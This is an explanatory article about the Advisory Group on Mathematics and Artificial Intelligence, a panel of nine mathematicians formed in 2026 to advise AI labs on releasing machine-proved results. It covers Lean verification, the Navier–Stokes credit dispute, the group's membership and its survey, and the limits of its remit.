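# The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study

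## Why the group was formed

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) is a panel of nine mathematicians that advises AI labs on how to present and release mathematical results. The Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, New Jersey, hosts the group, whose members are unpaid. AGMAI announced its formation on 21 September 2026 in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of significant results that the company attributed to an unreleased internal model. The group publishes its recommendations, which the labs are free to ignore.

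Nobody had an agreed procedure for a release like that. In August, Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who later became one of the nine, had told The Washington Post that the field had no norms yet for mathematics produced this way (*This may be the first academic profession*). The field's older procedure had developed around people who produce results slowly.

### How a result becomes accepted

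An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof or a counterexample. Someone who thinks they have an answer usually talks it through in seminars and sends it to experts. They then post a preprint, a paper made public before any formal check, on the free archive arXiv. A journal asks specialists to review the paper and publishes it if they find it correct and interesting enough.

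Publication is only about the midpoint of the process. In a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, wrote that it should be followed by a long period of talks, discussions and simplifications, ideally ending in a textbook account that a graduate student or even an undergraduate can learn from. Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, told The Washington Post, "A proof that doesn't get understood doesn't become adopted as part of the literature."

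Mathematicians can work through a machine's proof in the same way. One of ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 was an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite structure can approximate. It bridged a gap between two papers, from 2016 and 2019, by the mathematicians Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly wrote a follow-up that simplified the new result and built on it. Thom thought the new concepts came from people's engagement with the proof, not from the AI. Wood had done similar work in the spring, when she helped prepare a human-written version of OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns arrangements of points in the plane. So the procedure also worked for AI proofs, at least for a few results at a time. But in both cases specialists gave their own time to understanding what a model had produced, and a lab cannot increase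 the number of such specialists by buying more computers.

The procedure also needs someone to take responsibility for the paper. Wood complained in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that usually no human will take responsibility for AI output, which often contains plagiarism and poorly explained ideas and leaves out much of the scientific process.

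### What a Lean proof establishes

Labs partly answer the worry about correctness by formalizing proofs, which means rewriting them in a language that a computer program can check step by step. Most of the proofs discussed here use Lean, which is both a language and the program that checks it. The writer, human or machine, defines the objects involved, states the theorem in terms of those definitions, and then supplies the proof. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and what the writer has already proved. The word "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, so a finished proof should not contain it. OpenAI's ten August results met that standard. SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) that the company posted 249 pages of manuscripts, with Lean certificates for all ten results and no uses of "sorry".

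Lean finds false steps in a proof better than any person does. Looking for them is the most tedious part of a referee's job and the part at which referees most easily fail.

A Lean check does leave open whether the formal theorem is the one people asked about. Suppose a formal statement begins "for every flow with properties A and B", and a mistake in one definition means that no flow has both. Lean will correctly accept a proof, but the theorem applies to no flow. To rule this out, somebody who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the statement, though not the proof. This may not happen until long after the proof is finished. Four days after OpenAI published its large batch of results in October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, and that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements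 matched the original problems.

A certificate also does not explain anything. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI lab Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean code was 17.4 million lines long. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to read it. Mathematicians will learn from such a proof only through a separate written account, and Wood found in the summer that the best models wrote those badly, spending too long on the easy parts and rushing the hard ones.

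Lean is also silent on whose ideas a proof contains, which turned out to matter a good deal in September.

### From Leiden to Navier–Stokes

Mathematicians had been preparing for trouble for about a year. In September 2025, around 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University in the Netherlands to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months drafting a text, and on 2 June 2026 Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union, the discipline's worldwide body, endorsed the declaration, which had 2,616 signatories that month and more than 3,000 by August.

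Much of the declaration concerns the conduct of mathematicians. It says they should disclose the tools they use, take responsibility for correctness, and actively look for and credit the earlier work behind an AI-assisted result. The part relevant to AGMAI is the working group's objection to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper, on a timetable that suits the market and leaves no time for evaluation. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, describes one such case. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

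The same working group wrote that mathematicians have recognized standing in universities and in public policy, but no comparable role in the corporate decisions that increasingly shape their subject. In June, it asked professional organizations to prepare to step in if somebody claimed a major result by unconventional means, and such a case arose three months later.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air, water and blood move. For roughly 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution blows up, in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof that such a singularity can form, along with a Lean formalization.

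The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, presented both OpenAI's account of the work and that of its critics. On 1 September, people at the company heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set their new internal model to work on all the open ones. The model's agents, copies working in parallel, had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. Formalizing it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI executives told reporters that roughly 10,000 agents had taken part and that the work had cost "millions of dollars" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

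The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had made their breakthrough on 15 August. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions, which held all their drafts. He was told that the model had not looked up user data, and he got no answer when he asked about training again. He further alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, pushed to drop Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge works for a competitor, and that Bubeck responded to a threat to go public by asking, "Why would you ruin your career?"

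OpenAI gave a different account, saying that it contacted the pair once it had a checked proof and offered a joint announcement that would recognize their priority. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it became public, and said that the two proofs differ significantly. It also said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

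Both accounts say that the rumour came before OpenAI's effort. They disagree about what, if anything, the model had absorbed from the Codex sessions. OpenAI firmly denied that anyone had looked up a user's files, but it hedged about whether any user's files had entered the training data. Outsiders cannot check either claim. The proof is correct, but that does not settle the disagreement.

### The medallists' statement and the hundred results

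The Fields medallists' statement followed three days later, on 11 September. Tao, himself a medallist, said that it grew out of a week of discussions and that the signatories had skipped the kind of wide consultation done for the Leiden text because they thought the matter too urgent. Twenty-five medallists signed it initially and invited others to add their names.

Its central argument is that solving famous problems is, in the medallists' words, "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could reach one without them, and other mathematicians would then spend years taking those ideas up. Once a lab makes solving problems its target, it can produce solutions without advancing understanding, and the medallists warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could destroy fertile ground. They also complained that labs rush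 to announce results, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. And they worried about students, because supervisors often give them problems chosen to build skill, and a problem is much less useful for that once a model has solved it.

OpenAI publicly treated open problems as a benchmark. Alongside the Navier–Stokes proof, the company showed a chart of how its models did on a selected set of open problems. The new model scored nearly 48%, about three times the best score of its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026).

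The claim that this harms understanding is harder to judge. Kun and Thom's follow-up paper is evidence against the strong version of the claim, because in that case a machine's answer quickly led to human insight. The medallists granted that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study. Even Bubeck had told The Washington Post in August that mathematics is interesting only insofar as mathematicians learn from it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about pace, and about who will make sense of results that arrive faster than specialists can read them.

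Some who had been friendly to the labs were changing their minds. Howlett noted in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months before signing. Concerned mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics in the same week as the Navier–Stokes result, though the effort was under way before the news broke.

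The medallists' statement called on companies, mathematicians and society to address the problem urgently, but it contained no list of demands and did not say what a lab with a finished proof should do. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. Martin Hairer, who had signed the statement and became one of the group's nine members, describes this response as the original impetus for the group in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026).

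OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, the same day as the group's announcement, said that the company had begun training the model on 28 August. It said that in the 24 days since, the model had resolved Navier–Stokes and more than 100 other long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The pace had surprised OpenAI's mathematicians. The company gave no details of the new results.

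A doctoral student three years into a well-known open problem could not find out whether it was among the hundred. She risked finishing second to an unseen proof if she carried on, and abandoning an unsolved problem if she gave up. If she found a proof that same week, she could not show that she had found it before the model did, and if she had used ChatGPT, she would also face Buckmaster's question about where her drafts had gone. Her supervisor could not advise her, and a journal considering a paper on the problem would have known no more. Because the announcement covered most of mathematics and named no problems, a great many people whose problems were untouched had the same doubt.

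The events of 1 September had also shown that a rumour alone could start a race costing millions of dollars. Willison compared this to computer security, where word that a flaw exists can be enough for somebody with AI agents to find it. An official statement that a hundred problems had been solved was much stronger evidence than a rumour.

OpenAI may not have had a good option. Publishing everything at once without advice would have repeated, a hundred times over, the haste that the medallists had just condemned. If it had said nothing, people would have kept working on problems without knowing they were solved. A list of the problems without the proofs would have helped the student, but it would also have shown every rival lab exactly which problems to try. The company instead gave the field a general warning that no individual in it could act on, and published the results 15 days later,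 on 6 October, with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

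## Who the nine members are and whom they speak for

The mathematicians OpenAI approached did not want to sit on a company board. They agreed with OpenAI that they would set up an independent group instead, and they invited others to join. Of the nine members, five work mainly in the United States and four in Europe. Three have won the Fields Medal.

### The members

Martin Hairer holds posts at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, and at Imperial College London. He won the Fields Medal in 2014 for work on equations that describe systems with random noise. If the noise is rough enough, some terms in these equations have no obvious meaning, and his theory of regularity structures gives them one.

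Nikhil Srivastava, of the University of California, Berkeley, and its Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, works on problems that combine linear algebra and computer science. In 2013 he, Adam Marcus and Daniel Spielman solved the Kadison–Singer problem, which arose from the mathematics of quantum mechanics in 1959 and turned out to be equivalent to open questions in several other fields.

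Hairer and Srivastava had already worked together on First Proof, a test of AI systems that they and nine other mathematicians launched in February 2026. The systems tried ten questions from the organizers' own research. The organizers already had proofs and had kept them private, so a system that succeeded did not deprive anyone of an open problem, unlike one that did well on OpenAI's September benchmark.

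Camillo De Lellis, of the Institute for Advanced Study and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in L'Aquila, Italy, works in an area close to that of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. With László Székelyhidi, he showed how to construct highly irregular solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. He has also written papers with Buckmaster, who was in dispute with OpenAI over credit. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*, reported that De Lellis had signed the medallists' statement and that no other member of the group had. Hairer was one of the original 25 signatories, so the second claim is wrong and the first should be treated with some caution.

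Two members are algebraic geometers, who study the shapes that polynomial equations define. François Charles, of the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved most of the Tate conjecture for K3 surfaces in 2013. The conjecture connects the curves on a surface with the number of points it has over finite number systems. Ravi Vakil, of Stanford, is president of the American Mathematical Society for 2025 and 2026 and wrote *The Rising Sea*, a textbook many students use to learn algebraic geometry. In January 2026 he and four co-authors posted a paper containing a proof they had found with help from Google's Gemini, though they wrote the text themselves.

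Ulrike Tillmann, a topologist at Oxford, became director of the Isaac Newton Institute, a research centre in Cambridge, in 2021. Her work with Ib Madsen helped lead to a proof of Mumford's conjecture, which concerns the space of all possible geometries on a surface. She is a vice president of the International Mathematical Union. When the union endorsed the Leiden Declaration in June, she called mathematics "a profoundly human endeavour" and said it should always remain one, The Next Web reported.

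Melanie Matchett Wood, of Harvard, studies the statistics of number systems, such as how often and how badly unique factorization into primes fails in them. When The Harvard Crimson asked her about broader limits on the AI industry, days after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, she replied that she was "not expert enough" to speak about AI systems in general.

Edward Witten, of the Institute for Advanced Study, won the Fields Medal in 1990 and is the only physicist to have done so. He used quantum field theory to explain an invariant that mathematicians use to tell knots apart. Neither he nor the ninth member, Timothy Gowers, was among the 25 medallists who first signed the September statement.

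### Why Gowers did not sign

Gowers holds posts at the Collège de France in Paris and at Cambridge. He won the Fields Medal in 1998 for work on infinite-dimensional spaces and combinatorics. He has thought about machine mathematics for decades, and Silicon Reckoner, a blog critical of the technology industry's plans for mathematics, traces his forecasts of a mathematics without mathematicians back to 1999. Gowers has said the prospect does not make him particularly happy, but he thinks it very likely.

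Gowers's research group in Cambridge tried to make computers prove theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models now prove interesting theorems without that understanding, and Gowers admits that one of the group's main motivations has disappeared. He still closely examines what the models do well. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes his 12 August post on the difference between proving a statement and refuting one. A proof has to cover every case, but a refutation needs only one counterexample, so whoever is looking for one can keep guessing.

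Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration that came out of it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he wrote that this was not so much because of any concrete disagreement. He had more definite reasons for not signing the Fields medallists' statement. But in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, written six days after the statement appeared, Gowers (2026) agreed with much of it, including that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it.

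Gowers illustrated this from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes. The first four cubes are 1, 8, 27 and 64. The differences between them are 7, 19 and 37, the differences between those are 12 and 18, and the difference between those is 6. He noticed that the process always ends in a constant, which for nth powers is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This did not prove the theorem, but he understood the topic much better when he later studied it.

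Gowers objected to the statement's ranking of understanding above problem-solving. He thinks that mathematicians lie along a spectrum, as he had argued a quarter of a century earlier in his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. Some value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, while others value problems mainly because they lead to understanding. He thought mathematics had benefited from having both, and he did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. He also feared that the community would become bitterly divided, and said he was not setting himself up in an opposing camp.

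So Hairer and Gowers disagree about what mathematics is mainly for, which affects how much an unexplained proof is worth. On the medallists' view, a hundred such proofs achieve little until somebody has understood them, while a committed problem-solver can count each one as progress straight away. The disagreement has less effect on how a lab should publish a proof it already has, since people at both ends of Gowers's spectrum want correct statements, readable arguments and credit for earlier ideas. That probably explains how the two could work on the same recommendations.

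Twelve days after Gowers's post, the group published a document in which it called human understanding of mathematics "of paramount importance". This is compatible with his objection, since someone can think understanding is extremely important for the field without thinking every mathematician must value it above solving problems.

People in the field disagree more widely than these two do. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who calls understanding in some sense a luxury. Nguyen points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In his view, computer-checked machine proofs simply add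 to the theorems mathematicians can use.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) takes nearly the opposite position. Its members publicly pledge not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. Anyone who thinks mathematicians should have nothing to do with the labs would have turned down a seat on a panel that advises them, so a group with AGMAI's purpose was bound to lack that view.

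### Three meanings of "represent"

A person can represent a community because its members elected them, because they are typical of its members, or because they ask what it wants and act on its behalf. Representing a community in one of these ways does not guarantee representing it in another. For example, an elected parliament full of lawyers has a mandate but is not typical of the voters.

OpenAI picked some of AGMAI's members from the people it approached, and those members picked the rest. Mathematicians did not elect the group. By Сизов's account, it also controls its own membership, so mathematicians who dislike its advice cannot vote anybody out. Two members hold elected office elsewhere. The International Mathematical Union's member countries elected Tillmann, and the American Mathematical Society's members elected Vakil. But they sit on AGMAI as individuals, and it lists them under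 their universities and, in Tillmann's case, the Isaac Newton Institute, without mentioning either office.

A special election would have taken too long, since the union's General Assembly meets only once every four years. But the Leiden working group had asked professional bodies to prepare for such a case, and one of them could have appointed a panel much faster. That panel would have had an indirect mandate.

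Hairer wrote on 22 September that mathematicians hold a very broad range of views and that the nine members "clearly don't form a representative sample". They hold posts in the United States, Britain, France, Switzerland and Italy, and none of them works in Asia, Africa, Latin America or Australia.

The panel covers a fair amount of pure mathematics, with members in analysis, probability, number theory, combinatorics, topology and, if Witten counts as a geometer, two kinds of geometry. It has no logician, no statistician and nobody who works mainly on formalization, although it later recommended standards for formal proofs. Gowers, who has a theorem-proving group, comes closest to working on formalization. Even the Leiden workshop, which included historians and philosophers, had a surprising number of algebraic geometers, according to Gowers.

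All nine are established professors. The group has no doctoral students or postdocs (researchers on short contracts after the doctorate), who have the most to lose. If a machine solves a problem first, a professor loses some time, but a postdoc may lose the paper that would have led to the next job. Proofs and Prompts published a criticism of the medallists by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, alongside Nguyen's. Doğan complained that universities judge postdocs by their publication lists, and wrote that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thought 25 Fields medallists had wasted a chance to push for different rewards.

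A summit at Harvard the following month gave much more prominence to students and early-career mathematicians. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says that universities and funders must prioritize training, funding and empowering both groups. It also asks that partnerships with industry put people first, particularly trainees.

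A panel of nine picked at random could easily miss a few fields. If one mathematician in ten works in a certain field, the chance that the panel includes nobody from it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The absence of junior people is harder to attribute to chance. If students and postdocs make up a third of the research community, a random panel of nine would include none of them less than 3% of the time.

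Still, there are reasons to prefer senior people. A company finds it harder to ignore a Fields medallist than a doctoral student, and a professor with a permanent job risks less by annoying a company than a student who may one day want to work there. By contrast, mathematicians at all career stages run the Association for Human Mathematics, and anyone can join for free. But its pledges keep out people who work for the labs or want to, so although it includes more career stages than AGMAI, it represents a narrower range of opinion.

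AGMAI says it acts on the mathematical community's behalf. Hairer said its overarching aim was to represent the community's interests as well as it could, and he conceded that it might do a terrible job. A panel can disagree with most mathematicians and still serve their interests. But if Gowers is right about the spectrum, mathematicians do not share a single set of interests. The nine therefore had to find out what different mathematicians wanted, and they had about a week to do it.

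### The 600 replies

The nine members asked for outside views before they decided. AGMAI put a public form on its website the day it announced its formation, and Hairer said the members would also draw on conversations with colleagues and discussions on blogs. Wood told the Crimson that day that replies were already arriving and that it was too early to say what the new norms should be. Hairer wrote the next day that the group had not completely made up its mind.

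Eight days after the form went up, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reported more than 600 replies. It said the replies had informed a set of recommendations supported by "a clear plurality of respondents".

A plurality is the largest single group, whether or not it is more than half. Suppose a survey asks 600 people what a lab should do with a hundred finished proofs, and they reply as follows.

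| Preferred course | Replies |
|---|---:|
| Publish everything now | 240 |
| Publish one field at a time over a year | 200 |
| Publish each proof once a mathematician understands it | 120 |
| Publish nothing | 40 |

Publishing everything now has a clear plurality, with 40% of the replies and 40 more replies than the next option. But 320 people, or 53%, want the lab to publish more slowly, and they lose only because they disagree about how to slow down.

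The support AGMAI found may have been well above 40%, but it was probably not above half, because a panel of mathematicians would presumably have called that a "majority".

It is also unclear whether the plurality supported the recommendations as a package or each of them separately. If three equal groups of respondents each rejected a different one of three recommendations and supported the other two, each recommendation would have two-thirds support, but no respondent would support all three. The form also asked about one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details, while the recommendations address any lab whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Someone who wanted OpenAI to publish quickly because its announcement had left students in doubt might have advised a lab that had announced nothing to take its time.

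Self-selection is a bigger problem than any of this. The people who replied were those who heard about the form within a few days, cared enough to fill it in and thought advising the labs was worthwhile. If a fifth of mathematicians hold some strong view and are four times as likely as everyone else to reply, they will make up half of the replies. Collecting 60,000 replies instead of 600 would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

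For comparison, nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the medallists' statement by 22 September, according to Hairer. Signing a statement takes less work than answering a survey, so the gap in numbers does not mean much. But readers cannot tell from the total whether the 600 responses came almost entirely from those signatories or largely from people who had refused to sign.

Such a consultation is still useful for finding arguments. One postdoc who explains a problem that nine professors had overlooked can improve the advice, even if the postdoc's opinions are unusual. For this purpose 600 replies are a lot, more than the nine members could have gathered in a week of talking to colleagues.

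Outsiders cannot see how the group used the survey replies. AGMAI had promised not to make replies public without the writers' approval. This was reasonable, because a student may not want a future employer to read what she thinks of OpenAI or of her own department. The group could still have published totals without names, but its account of the survey gave no percentages and did not divide the respondents by country, field or career stage. Even a rough count by career stage would have shown whether students and postdocs, who had no seat on the panel, had responded.

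## What the group is asked to advise on

On 21 September, OpenAI and AGMAI each published an account of what the group would do. Both cover the release of OpenAI's results. OpenAI also expected the members to help judge how important the results were, which the group had not offered to do.

The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков* (2026) that OpenAI planned to consult the group's members when assessing the significance of new results, preparing those results for publication, and deciding how to present them to researchers. OpenAI also wanted advice on academic and professional standards, and on how people could use AI tools to do and learn mathematics.

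AGMAI described its role in broader terms and promised less, offering to advise AI companies on their dealings with mathematicians and mathematical research, including how to present and release results responsibly.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | AGMAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the advice | OpenAI | Any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly |
| Significance of results | Members help assess it | Not mentioned |
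| Release of results | Members help prepare and coordinate it | Members advise on responsible presentation and release |
| Academic standards | Members advise on them | Not listed separately |
| Tools for research and learning | Members advise on their use | Not mentioned |
| Pace of OpenAI's internal work | Excluded | Not mentioned |

Advice on standards or tools would fit within AGMAI's broad wording, so those differences may not matter much, but the difference over significance does. Anybody can read and criticize the rules that a panel writes when it advises on release, but when a panel tells a company which of its theorems are important, outsiders have to trust that judgment until they can see the theorems. In the one-line description that accompanies its post, OpenAI went further and described the group as helping to "guide the review and communication" of results. Mathematicians usually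 take "review" to mean that a specialist has read the paper and looked for mistakes, which AGMAI did not promise to do.

OpenAI also described the group's reach more broadly than the group itself did. Сизов reported that OpenAI called it a bridge to the mathematical community and the general public. The group called itself "one possible channel of communication", which allows for others, such as the professional societies.

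Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the members did not want a special relationship with OpenAI and wanted to be able to give any company the same advice. This is easy when the advice is about publishing rules, but it could cause serious problems when the group is asked for opinions on unpublished proofs. If OpenAI and Anthropic each asked in confidence how important a proof of the same open problem was, the members would know that both labs had a proof but could not tell either of them. A rumour had already set off a race on 1 September, and an unguarded remark to either lab could start another.

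### Correctness, novelty, significance and dissemination

"Assessing a result" can mean at least four things, and people who are good at one may have no special ability at another.

A proof is correct if every step follows from the earlier ones and the last step is the theorem the author claims. Lean can check most of this. It can also list every axiom a proof depends on, which would make it easy to catch an axiom equivalent to the theorem itself. One reader of Peter Woit's blog worried that such an axiom might be somewhere in a million lines of Lean. Spotting a faulty definition still takes a specialist. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommended that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice", as Harvard CMSA reported, with subject experts guiding the work on libraries of formal mathematics.

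Novelty has two parts, the statement and the proof. A theorem may be new even if the main idea of its proof comes from an earlier paper that the author does not cite. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an announcement of the Leiden Declaration, raises the question of how anyone can tell whether an AI proof is truly new or a clever reformulation of existing work. Lean cannot help with this, and the people who prompted the model may not know either, since they may never have read the paper the idea came from.

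Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, proposed a partial remedy the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) noted that everyone was asking whether the proof was correct or understandable, and thought they should also ask, "exactly how was this done?" Experimental scientists have to describe their apparatus, and Woit wanted mathematicians who use AI agents to describe theirs, including the prompts, when they gave them and the model's training data.

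A commenter objected that nobody asks this of human mathematicians, whose best ideas may come to them during chores, and that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics. Woit replied that mathematicians needed to know how the new tools were getting their results, and that reproducibility was not the point. I think Woit had the stronger argument when it comes to judging novelty.

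People often cannot reconstruct where an idea came from. Another comment, signed Peter Shor (the name of the MIT mathematician known for a quantum factoring algorithm), described somebody who mentioned a problem and an approach to a researcher elsewhere, and soon afterward saw that researcher post a similar result. Little could establish what had happened in that case, but a lab can keep every prompt and intermediate draft, so there would at least be records to examine.

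Significance is how much a result changes what other mathematicians know or can do. No program tests for it, and specialists' opinions of a theorem can shift for decades. In the spring, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture. *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collects some early opinions. One mathematician called the problem "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry". Another would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Only the second remark assesses the result itself, and it is a quick opinion.

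OpenAI's phrase "long-standing open problems" also describes the questions, but it is ambiguous. A problem may have stayed open for 40 years because many people tried to solve it and failed, or because somebody mentioned it at the end of a paper and everyone forgot it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in August that mathematics has many open problems that nobody has tackled directly for years, which gives language models room to try new arguments. Some mathematicians told the paper's reporters that AI results had yet to open up significant new areas of theory.

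Dissemination covers where, when and in what form to publish a result, and what to publish with it. These are mostly questions about how people should act, so a panel can advise on releasing proofs it hasn't read, just as an editor can require authors to cite earlier work before seeing their papers.

### A famous theorem with an old method

These judgements differ when a computer-checked proof settles a famous question without a new method. The four-colour theorem came close to being such a case long before language models. It states that any map on a plane can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 configurations and having a computer check them. They improved the techniques considerably, but their basic strategy went back to a failed proof of 1879. In 2005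 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof-checking program verified in full.

The theorem is correct, and it was new in 1976, though much of the strategy was not. Its significance is harder to judge. Many mathematicians had hoped for a proof that explained why four colours are enough, and a list of configurations did not explain it. Anyone who shares the Fields medallists' view that a solution is a proxy for understanding will consider the theorem less significant for that reason. Nguyen, who is content to use theorems that nobody fully understands, would presumably rate it higher.

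Even Nguyen's view doesn't settle how much a particular theorem is worth, because that depends on what people can do with it. A proof with no new method can matter a great deal, or hardly at all outside its own problem. Mathematicians had proved many results on the assumption that the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Once Alpöge and Anthropic's models had proved the hypothesis, those results no longer needed the assumption, whether or not anyone could follow the proof. Far fewer results depended on the four-colour theorem when it was proved.

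If a lab's model had found the four-colour proof in September 2026, the lab could truthfully announce that it had solved a problem more than a century old and that a computer had checked every step. Many readers would conclude that the model had discovered something deep, although the announcement would show only that the proof was correct and the problem famous. Another commenter on Woit's post predicted that a lab would similarly answer requests for an explanation by pointing out that Lean had verified the proof.

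The advice on publishing would be much the same whichever side was right about the result's significance. The lab should state the theorem precisely, supply a readable proof and the formal code, credit the 1879 strategy, and admit that the method is mostly old. Significance would matter more for later decisions, such as how many specialists should spend a year on the proof and who should pay them.

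### What the group has judged

AGMAI has so far made public judgements about dissemination and left the other three questions to others. In its September recommendations, it asks the labs to formalize their proofs as far as possible, which deals with much of correctness, and to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, which deals with part of novelty. Where a mathematician fully understands a paper, AGMAI wants that person to take it through ordinary peer review, where referees would consider all of these questions.

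The group did not say who should judge the significance of proofs that nobody yet understands, though its advice depends on somebody doing so. It wants labs to support the work of understanding their results, at a level that depends on "the importance and complexity" of what they release. It also wants existing nonprofits, rather than the labs or the group itself, to decide which efforts get support. Those nonprofits would probably have to judge which theorems were important to divide the money.

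Individual members have been blunter than the group. Hairer wrote of recent high-profile results appearing with "abject levels of scholarship", and Wood complained of plagiarism. Both were criticizing how labs write up and credit their work, not judging whether a particular theorem was important.

When OpenAI published its results in October, it described the group's contribution in similarly limited terms. It said it had consulted the group to develop best practices, and had used the group's advice and public recommendations in deciding how to release the results. This description is closer to what AGMAI had offered in September than to OpenAI's own list.

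It is unclear whether the members saw any of the results before October. Hairer wrote that they had signed nothing restricting their public statements or their choice of whom to consult, "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". Those requirements suggest that the members expected to learn something confidential. That could have been a proof, but it could also have been a list of problems, a release date or the company's plans.

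However, AGMAI's own wording is weak evidence that it knew the results only from OpenAI's description. It referred to results that OpenAI "report have been produced by their internal model". The group could also have written this if it had read the proofs but could not confirm that a model had written them.

The timetable is better evidence, because the group published its recommendations eight days after announcing its formation. Even if the nine members had divided the more than 100 proofs among themselves, each would have had to read at least 11 in that time, mostly outside their own specialities, while also dealing with over 600 survey replies. They may have started earlier, since OpenAI had approached some of them before the announcement, but a few extra days would not have been enough to review the results properly. They could have read a list of titles in an afternoon, which would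 have shown them which problems were famous but not whether the proofs contained new ideas.

### No power to decide, and no brief on pace

AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company, and it stated at the outset that each company is responsible for its own decisions. Journal referees also only give advice, but they advise an editor who can reject the paper, whereas AGMAI advises the company that produced the paper and will publish it. If OpenAI rejects a recommendation, the members can object publicly but cannot stop publication.

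AGMAI approves nothing, so OpenAI also cannot blame it for a missing citation or a misleading announcement. A company could shift blame that way if its outside board had approved the release.

OpenAI's other limit was that the group would not be responsible for advising it on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics, according to the company's post as quoted by Сизов. iXBT described the exclusion a little differently, as covering how OpenAI should develop its internal mathematical models. A lab makes a model better at mathematics by training it, and separately decides how many open problems to give it and how much computing power to use on them. Mathematicians have no special expertise in training models, but they know what happens to a field when somebody solves many of its open problems at once. The wording that Сизов quotes seems broad enough to exclude advice on both training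 and the use of models on open problems.

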